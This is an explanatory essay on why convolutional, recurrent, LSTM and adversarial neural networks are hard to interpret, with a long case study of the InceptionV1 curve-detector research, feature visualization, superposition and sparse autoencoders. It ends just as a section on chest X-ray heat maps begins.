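# Why convolutional, recurrent and adversarial neural networks are hard to interpret

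## What a black box is and how the four kinds of network compute

A neural network is a computer program that calculates an output, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as an X-ray image, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them automatically, one batch of examples after another, until the outputs are close enough to the right answers. Anyone who has the trained network can print every weight and every intermediate value it calculates for a particular X-ray, and still be unable to explain how it gets from the image to the diagnosis.

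Four kinds of network have this problem in somewhat different forms. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) mostly handle images. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) handle sequences, such as text or hourly measurements, one step at a time. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with an extra memory. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce new images. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, have replaced GANs in much of image generation. As of 2026, CNNs are still common in medical imaging and LSTMs in river forecasting.

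### Black boxes, secrecy and opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Neural networks remain black boxes even to experts who have full access to their weights, a problem called technical opacity. Secrecy and lack of training can also keep people from understanding a network, but these are more ordinary obstacles. If a hospital cannot examine a diagnostic program because the vendor keeps the weights secret, a different contract would solve the problem. A doctor who has the weights but doesn't know the mathematics could, at least in principle, learn it in a course.

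Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the phrase "black box", arguing that people know the mechanism of these systems because people designed and built them. That is true of the parts people designed, such as the equations of an LSTM, which are short and familiar to engineers in the field. But an LSTM that forecasts floods uses the same equations as one that flags infections. The two differ in their weights, which nobody designed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Knowing the equations does not meet their standard for understanding a mechanism, which is that people can use what they know of it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or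 to achieve another goal, such as controlling the network.

### Which properties of a network make it opaque

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tries to find out where the opacity comes from, and first separates two kinds. A network has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters (the weights, plus some added constants). Doctors explain diagnoses in both ways. They may point to the input ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past cases ("your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer").

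Søgaard then tests five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity. He adds each one separately to a small model that everyone agrees is transparent and asks whether the model has become opaque. His transparent models are the decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and the Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input on its own and then combines it.

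| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with real numbers instead of symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that do not change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities with no meaning fixed in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

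The negative answers rest on counterexamples. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and small versions of it are easy to follow. A decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and blue cylinders and red boxes in the other, is nonlinear but easy to apply. Two nonlinear steps in a row can also be easy to follow. Suppose one rule triples any number above 30 and adds 4, and a second rule then multiplies any result above 15 by 4 and adds 3. It takes a minute with a pencil to work out that inputs up to 15 stay unchanged, inputs above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19. As for instrumentality, physicists use "mass" as shorthand for volume times density, and a decision tree that branches on such a compound quantity is no harder to read.

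Size makes a model opaque for a different reason, which is that people can keep only so much in mind at once. A reader can follow a verdict on a brief film review in which four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, but not one in which thousands of words each affect the verdict slightly, even though the arithmetic is just as simple. A big Naive Bayes model still has no training-opacity, because each parameter is a statistic that anyone can recompute from the data, whereas a network with only two parameters has it, because the final value of each may depend on millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded.

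Søgaard shows that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and he reports finding no small inference-opaque model in the literature. He calls the claim that no such model exists a "bold empirical hypothesis" and does not prove it. The hypothesis is easier to assess after looking at the actual computations.

### Convolutional networks

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, a filter, across it. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. *Deep learning the atmospheric boundary layer height* (2020) treats the result as a degree of similarity between the filter and that patch of the image. Real layers take in several grids at once, called channels: three for the red, green and blue of a colour photograph, and often hundreds deeper in the network. Each filter then produces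 one new channel:

z(k, i, j) = b(k) + Σ w(k, c, m, n) · x(c, i + m, j + n)

a(k, i, j) = max(0, z(k, i, j))

x(c, i, j) is the input value in channel c at row i and column j, and w(k, c, m, n) is the weight that filter k applies to channel c at row m and column n of the filter. The sum Σ runs over all input channels and all positions in the filter. The bias b(k) is a constant that training also sets. The second line applies a common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a(k, i, j), is the activation, the value that one unit of the network passes to the next layer.

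A 3×3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right. On a patch with such an edge, where every row is 0, 0, 1, the weighted sum is 3. On a uniform patch it is 0. On the mirror image of the first patch it is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without this nonlinearity, a stack of such layers would compute nothing more than a single linear operation can.

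*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists two design choices that distinguish convolution from a layer in which every unit connects to every input. They are local connectivity, meaning that each unit takes its input from a small patch, and weight sharing, meaning that the same filter is used at every position. Sharing keeps the number of parameters down. According to Raschka's chapter on computer vision, *Part 2*, the number of parameters is the product of the filter's height, its width, the number of input channels and the number of output channels, plus one bias per output channel. In a 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 128, each filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, so the 128 filters have 73,728 weights, or 73,856 parameters with the biases. The layer performs far more multiplications than that because it applies the same weights at every position. If its output is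 56 positions high and 56 wide, it applies them 3,136 times, which takes about 231 million multiplications per image.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network takes in a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The basic update is

h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the list of inputs at time t, h(t) is the new hidden state and h(t−1) the previous one. W is a table of weights that acts on the input, U is a table of weights that acts on the old hidden state, and b is a list of biases. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. W, U and b stay the same at every step, and the hidden state usually starts as zeros. Two steps written out in full give

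h(2) = tanh(W x(2) + U tanh(W x(1) + b) + b)

and after a hundred steps the expression has a hundred layers of brackets. Whatever trace the first input leaves has by then gone through the same mixing table U ninety-nine times, along with everything that arrived later.

This is one reason why recurrent networks are awkward to study. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) gives others. One unit of the hidden state may respond to many inputs, and one input may affect many units. The data often follow complicated rules, such as grammar. The inputs are also often discrete items like words, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so methods that nudge an input and watch the effect work poorly on them.

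The long chain also makes training harder. To adjust the weights, the training procedure calculates gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and carries them back through every step. A gradient multiplied by 0.5 at each step shrinks to about a thousandth of its size after ten steps, while one multiplied by 1.5 grows almost sixtyfold. Plain recurrent networks therefore have difficulty connecting an output with a much earlier input.

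### LSTMs

The LSTM deals with this by adding a cell state, a longer-lasting memory that changes only through gates. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) uses LSTMs to model rivers and gives the LSTM's six equations. In the version below, numbers mark the four separate sets of weights.

| Equation | What it calculates |
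|---|---|
| f(t) = σ(W₁ x(t) + U₁ h(t−1) + b₁) | Forget gate: how much of each old memory value to keep |
| i(t) = σ(W₂ x(t) + U₂ h(t−1) + b₂) | Input gate: how much new information to let into each memory cell |
| g(t) = tanh(W₃ x(t) + U₃ h(t−1) + b₃) | Cell input: the new information itself |
| o(t) = σ(W₄ x(t) + U₄ h(t−1) + b₄) | Output gate: how much of each memory cell to pass on |
| c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t) | Cell state: what remains of the old memory plus the new information |
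| h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | Hidden state: what the next step and the output layer receive |

As before, x(t) is the input and h(t) the hidden state. Each W and U is a set of weights, and each b is a set of biases. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate is shut at 0 and fully open at 1. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. The third equation is the plain recurrent update, except that its result has to pass through a gate before it reaches the memory.

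The fifth equation gives the LSTM its long memory. It multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate, without passing it through a mixing table or squeezing it. If a forget gate stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of a stored value remains after a hundred steps; if it stays at 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent remains. Training can thus produce some cells that hold a value for months and others that lose it within days.

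Gate names such as "forget gate" describe only what an equation allows. They don't identify what a particular cell holds or what makes the gate close, because both depend on the weights.

In an LSTM with 65 inputs and 256 hidden units, each of the four sets has 256 × 65 = 16,640 weights for the inputs, 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights for the previous hidden state and 256 biases. That makes 82,432 parameters per set and 329,728 in total. PyTorch's *LSTM* keeps two bias lists per set instead of one, which raises the total to 330,752, but the additional 1,024 biases don't change what the network can compute.

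### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN is a method of training more than it is a new type of layer, and its parts are often convolutional networks themselves. It involves two of them. The generator G takes a latent vector z, which is a list of random numbers, and calculates an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and calculates D(x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks play a game over one quantity, V:

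min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random latent vectors z in the second. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative and rises towards zero as the number approaches 1. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. It adjusts the generator to lower V by producing images to which the discriminator gives high values. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one, V is about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and outputs 0.5 every time, V is −log 4, or about −1.39.

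In practice the two networks take turns, and Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once, then the generator once, and repeated. They noticed that early in training the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with almost complete certainty. The second term then goes flat and gives the generator hardly any gradient, so they trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but a stronger gradient at the start.

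They proved what the end point is. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability density of x among real images and p_g(x) its density among generated ones. Against that discriminator, the generator does best exactly when the two densities are equal, and then D(x) is one half everywhere. The proof assumes that G and D can be any functions at all. Real networks have a limited number of weights, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why the classical guarantees of convergence fail for them: as a function of the weights, V no longer has the simple bowl or dome shape that those guarantees require. One known failure is a generator that turns many different latent vectors into the same image.

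The objective applies only to the finished images. No term in it ties any number in z to a tree, a window or a shadow on a lung, or requires the generator to build an image in stages that people would recognise. The generator also contains no formula for p_g, so it can produce images but offers no direct way to calculate how probable each one was.

### Why size alone is not the difficulty

An LSTM with 329,728 parameters is tiny by current standards, but it is harder to understand than a price list with as many entries. Each price means something by itself, and a customer needs only one at a time. A network's weights mean little individually and have to be understood together, as the filters of convolutional networks show.

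The first layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 34,848 weights in all. These weights multiply pixels directly, so researchers can draw each filter as a small colour picture, and the pictures show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. Shahroudnejad compares these with the second layer of a small demonstration network, which has 20 filters of 5 × 5 × 16 weights, or 8,000 in all. Although this layer has fewer weights, drawing its filters the same way produces patterns that make little sense to people, because the weights multiply the outputs of the previous layer and nobody knows offhand what those outputs correspond to in the image.

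A unit in the deeper layers often does not stand for one thing, which makes it harder to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who studied individual units found many that respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that one proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The same network can also have many different printouts because, as Søgaard points out, the parts of a layer can change places without affecting what the network computes. Even ten parts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

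This changes what Søgaard's result means, though it probably doesn't refute it. He grants in a footnote that parameters can play more or less complex roles, and that one architecture may need a million of them to express what another expresses in a thousand. His argument shows that a person who merely inspects a big enough model will fail to follow it. It doesn't establish how hard the model is to summarise, which can differ enormously between two models of equal size. A layer of edge detectors has a short, accurate description, but nobody has found one for most deeper layers.

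Søgaard describes the remedy for inference-opacity as a kind of summary, and the shorter a summary is, the more likely it is to misstate the original. Cutting a network down does not avoid this trade-off. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network that had a million. Heat maps over an image are far shorter, but Søgaard cites evidence that the existing methods of making them are unreliable. Fidelity is the usual word for how closely an explanation or a simplified copy matches what the original model does.

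### How researchers look inside

Most attempts to explain a network are post-hoc explanations, in which someone trains the network first and then uses a separate method to explain its outputs. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is designed so that people can follow its own computation.

Attribution, the most familiar post-hoc method, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One simple version, which Shahroudnejad describes, slides a grey square over an image and records how far the probability of the correct class drops at each position. Another uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each pixel slightly. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Attribution shows which parts of the input contributed to the output, but not what the network computed from them.

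Researchers can instead examine the inside of a network with a probe, a separate and very simple model. They record the network's activations on many inputs and train the probe to predict a chosen quantity from them, such as a patient's age. If the probe predicts age well on new patients, the activations contain information about age.

A probe can recover information from a network's activations that the network does not use. Bones change with age, so in a network that detects fractures in X-rays, many activations will vary with age too. A probe may then recover a patient's age accurately even if the fracture score would be the same without that information. Probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, divides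 the available techniques into observational ones, which address what information a network encodes, and interventional ones, which address what information it relies on.

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights to see what happens to the output. Researchers call it ablation when they set them to zero. In the fracture example, they would remove the part of the activations from which the probe recovered age, run the X-rays again and compare the scores. A network is easier to test this way than a human expert. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses sleep apnoea in another man with bushy eyebrows. Nobody can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, and Mary may not know herself. If a network had made the diagnosis, researchers could paint out the eyebrows, or zero the units that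 respond to them, and repeat the diagnosis as often as they liked.

Interventions can also mislead. If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, other units may hold the same information. If the output changes a lot, setting the units to zero may have put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which would have caused errors whatever those units represented. Careful experimenters therefore also remove randomly chosen parts of the same size, or replace the activations with values from a different input instead of zeros, and check whether the effect is still there.

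## InceptionV1, an image classifier whose units were studied one by one

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and its top prediction is correct about 69 per cent of the time. Newer classifiers are more accurate, but InceptionV1 remains a standard subject for researchers who study how networks work internally. In 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI began a project on it called Circuits. In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) proposed to work out what each of the network's roughly 10,000 units responds to and trace the connections between them.

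A filter applies the same weights at every position, so the Circuits researchers treat the whole channel it produces as one unit and ask what kind of image patch activates it. They name units by layer and number, so 3b:379 is unit 379 of layer 3b, which is the fifth of twelve main layers.

### Feature visualization

The photographs that activate a unit most can leave it unclear what the unit responds to, because photographs contain many things at once. Many of the top images for 3b:379 show clocks, which could mean that the unit detects clocks, dials, or just round edges.

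Feature visualization produces an image for the purpose instead. Researchers start from random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. They adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Done without precautions, this usually ends in a speckled pattern that activates the unit strongly and means nothing to people. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the usual remedies as one formula:

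z* = the z that maximises f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

Here f is the unit's activation, and z describes the image as a mixture of wave patterns, which the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ turns into pixels. Working with waves makes it easier to keep fine speckle out of the image. The random alteration τ, such as a crop or added noise, changes at every step, so the final image has to activate the unit under many slightly different conditions.

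For 3b:379, the result is a curve at a particular angle, with contrasting colours on either side. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure with an extra term that rewarded variety, and still got only curves.

### Ten units that respond to curves

Layer 3b has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether units beyond the first layer or two represent anything that people can name. Curves made a good test because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone accepted that units could detect, and because a computer can draw as many curves as researchers need.

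Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 3b:379. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, patches without a curve, and curves at least 45 degrees off the unit's orientation. Activation strength separated the groups well. However, strong activations are very rare. The unit is active in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the weak cases. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output.

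*Curve Detectors* attributes much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had stared at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and a closer look at some "unrelated" patches revealed faint curves. This explanation may well be right, but the closer look relied on feature visualization, so it wasn't an entirely independent check.

Drawings gave cleaner results. The researchers drew curves at every orientation and many radii and recorded each unit's response. They took this method from neuroscience, where a plot of the responses is called a tuning curve. Some drawings activated a unit by as much as 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. Each unit responded most to curves at its own orientation, and as its response fell, the next unit's rose. Rotating real photographs had the same effect. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp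 angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. But barely visible changes in a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also examined the weights that produce the units' responses. Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve units. A 5×5 grid of weights connects a 3a curve unit to a 3b curve unit of the same orientation. The large positive weights in this grid lie along an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The 3b unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. The weights from 3a units of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the 3b unit.

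A good account of how a network works should let people rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand so that it built curves from lines and edges in the way they believed InceptionV1 does. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, over a range of radii and orientations. This is the best evidence in the study, because a wrong account of the main weights would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The account is still incomplete. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and their 5×5 grids combine two successive steps while ignoring a ReLU between them.

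### When feature visualizations mislead

Few other units have been studied this closely. For most, the evidence is a feature visualization and a set of example photographs, so the reliability of the visualizations matters.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that anyone who controls a network can make its visualizations show whatever they like. In their example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the sort of synthetic image that appears during feature visualization. The wiring amounts to this, with k a large constant:

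B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, B is 0 and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, C is 0 and A equals D. So the new unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues made this change to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

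Most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with, so the team also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. For each output unit, which corresponds to one category, they made a visualization, an image meant to activate that unit as strongly as possible. They then compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same category. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the visualization for the cat output was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

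Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting feature visualizations can guarantee correctly predicting even whether a new photograph will bring a unit closer to its maximum or its minimum activation. A feature visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function, and two functions can share their maximum and minimum while differing everywhere in between. The proof covers the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Still, Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization to come up with ideas rather than to confirm them.

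*Feature Accentuation* is a reply to this criticism. Its method starts from a real photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image x that maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ‖g(τ(x)) − g(τ(x₀))‖

The function g gives the activations in an early layer, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalizes moving them away from those of the original photograph. The result is the same photograph with whatever activates the unit exaggerated. For example, InceptionV1 misclassified one picture of archery as a chainsaw, and the exaggerated version showed that it had treated the arrows' orange tips as a handle and their grey shafts as a blade.

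On a similarity test like that of Geirhos and colleagues, these images matched photographs of their category more closely than the photographs matched one another. This is partly because the method starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations. People can also misread the images. If asked to exaggerate "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, the method adds bus-like details that the network never detected there, so *Feature Accentuation* recommends masking the result with a heat map. It also reports a test in which people had to pick which of two new images would strongly activate a unit. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with example photographs and 58.4 per cent with exaggerated ones. The difference between example and exaggerated photographs was statistically significant on average across features, but guessing would be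 right 50 per cent of the time.

The problem was still open in 2026. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that synthetic images tend to drift away from anything natural, while sets of example photographs can change a lot with the activation threshold a researcher picks. They use a diffusion model to generate realistic images that activate a chosen feature, but these images depend on what the diffusion model has learned as well as on the network under study.

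The case for the curve units remains fairly strong despite this. The similarity test concerned output units, and the drawn curves and the rebuilt circuit are a different kind of evidence. *Curve Detectors* does rely on feature visualization to argue that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, cause the units to respond. That claim would be much weaker without the drawings and the weights, and nobody has done the equivalent work for most units in the network.

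### Units with several meanings

Researchers have found readable units in other networks too, including units in image generators that match objects, and directly readable channels in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. But InceptionV1 also has many units like 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether some subtle shared property might explain this, but feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with nothing in common that they could see. Units like this are called polysemantic, and they make connections very hard to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

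One group of connections shows a possible origin of such units. Layer 4c has a car unit, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car unit. The weights spread the car information over several units, most of which mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

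A small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how three features, here called cat, car and clock, can fit into two units. Each feature has a direction, the pair of values it adds to the two units when present at full strength. The directions are (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for car and (−0.5, −0.87) for clock. Drawn as arrows, they have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart.

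The next layer measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying each of the two units' values by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products. If only a cat is present, the cat reading is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The car and clock readings should be zero, but the car reading is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the clock reading is also −0.5. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative.

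| Features present | Values of the two units | Readings for cat, car, clock | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and clock | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, the units have the same values as for an empty image, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of images, about 99 per cent of the images that contain any feature contain exactly one, and their readings are perfect. The readings are wrong in half of all images if each feature is present in half of them.

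Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained very small networks to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues warn, however, that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

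A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though there is enough room for both and the features don't interfere with each other. The car unit in layer 4c is therefore better evidence of superposition than 4e:55, because the researchers could follow the car feature from its own unit into a set of units shared with other features.

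### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

If features are directions and not units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Let x be the list of activations at one position in one image. The autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ(x), never negative, for each item i on its list and then reconstructs x as

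x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of item i and b is a constant list. Training adjusts the strengths' formula and the directions together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with each strength, so training favors solutions that use only a few items for each x. The directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction, because otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. Researchers choose λ. If it is too small, many items are active at once and few of them mean much, and if it is too large, the copy is poor.

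Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to InceptionV1's first five layers. In layer 3b, the list had eight times as many features as the set of units she trained on. The ten known curve units leave gaps in the circle of orientations, including two large ones. *Curve Detectors* had suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations, help to fill these gaps. When Gorton tested her features on the same kind of drawn curves, some matched the known units closely and others responded most strongly to orientations inside the gaps. These curve detectors were already in the layer, but they were spread over several units, so nobody studying one unit at a time could see them.

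She also analyzed unit 3b:359, a double curve unit. The autoencoder decomposed it mainly into three features: a curve at one orientation, a curve at the other, and a double curve. To test whether the double curve was real, she trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The double curve weakened and the two single curves grew stronger, so the double curve was probably a by-product of the method. The check was sensible, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on λ, which the researcher sets.

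Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. She examines what the features respond to but does not test whether later layers use them.

### One loop instead of many detectors

A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction that can only be stronger or weaker, but a curve's orientation can turn smoothly through 360 degrees. Suppose that turning the curve moves the activations around a circle of radius 1. Four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, are enough to reproduce any point on the circle. A point at 45 degrees then needs two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total penalty of 1.41, whereas a single direction at 45 degrees would have a penalty of only 1. When many directions are available, the penalty therefore favours using a separate one for each slice of the circle.

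Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026) that this happened to the curves. They say the known units and the autoencoder features both give "a fractured view" of one continuous manifold, here a closed loop that the activations trace as a curve rotates.

Their tool, the block-sparse featurizer, sorts directions into blocks. It reconstructs the activations as

x̂ = Σ z(g) D(g)

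where D(g) is the set of directions in block g and z(g) is a short list of coordinates along them. One version keeps only the few blocks whose coordinates have the greatest overall length and sets the others to zero. Inside a block that stays on, the coordinates can take any values, positive or negative, at no extra charge. The length thus gives how strongly a feature is present, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and the coordinates give which version of it is present, such as a curve at 70 degrees.

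A single block was active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues allowed it 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. They rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees and split the block's output into waves. A wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, one that repeats every 180 degrees for 18 per cent, and one that repeats every 120 degrees for 12 per cent. They use the 180-degree wave to explain why some families of curve units respond similarly to a curve and its opposite, which the Circuits researchers had noticed but not explained.

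Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of sparse autoencoders, not a property of the network. Their evidence that blocks are the better description is good, though some of the tests favour their method. On artificial data with known loops and surfaces, a single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a shape's variation, while a single autoencoder item recovered about 53 per cent. But they built those data by adding up shapes of the kind that blocks can represent, and an autoencoder item is a single direction, which can't reproduce a circle however well it is trained. Any closed loop can also be written as a sum of waves, so the more important finding is that only three waves carry 89 per cent, which they compared with a random baseline. The loop was also found in the activations of one layer. To show that later layers use it as a single feature, researchers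 would have to move the activations along the loop and check that the output changes as expected.

The curve units are the best-understood part of the network, yet researchers have twice changed their minds about what to study there. They studied ten units in 2020, a larger set of directions in 2024 and one loop in 2026. With each method, researchers found features of the form it assumed, and they questioned that form only when someone tried a different one. The earlier findings still hold as descriptions of behaviour, since the ten units respond to curves as reported and the hand-built network still works, but the account of what those units are part of has changed. Anybody can test a claim about curve units by drawing a curve, but features deep in a network, or in a network that reads medical scans, rarely allow such a check. For those features, there is less reason to be confident that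 a unit or an autoencoder item is the right thing to interpret.

### How much remains unexplained

The ten curve units make up about a thousandth of the network. The Circuits researchers expected studying them to take a week, but it took months. They maintain that visualizations and example photographs usually make the main function of a group of units clear at a glance, but Geirhos and colleagues question this kind of evidence.

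In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the units of the first five layers into groups such as edge and texture detectors, but even in these early layers they could not classify some units. Gorton later used an autoencoder to break one of these down into a mixture of brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex edge patterns.

Progress in the seven later layers has been patchier. From layer 3a onwards, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Some features are concentrated in one branch, as curve features are in the 5×5 branch of layer 3b, and researchers call this branch specialization. To save computing time, Gorton had trained her autoencoder for layer 3b on the 5×5 branch alone. When she later trained one on the whole layer, she found that many features are spread across branches,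 and that even the most specialized feature has only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Her original list must therefore have missed some features.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, went on to study layers 4a to 4e. His autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position instead of using a sparsity penalty. In the 5×5 branches, he found features for animals in particular poses in layer 4b and for particular kinds of animal in 4d and 4e. Colour features in 4d were concentrated in a 1×1 branch. These are examples, and he says he has no full catalogue.

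None of these studies traces how InceptionV1 processes a photograph all the way from pixels to label. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model, and five years later Bozoukov still listed understanding InceptionV1 as a whole as future work.

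## Heat maps for chest X-ray networks, tested against radiologists

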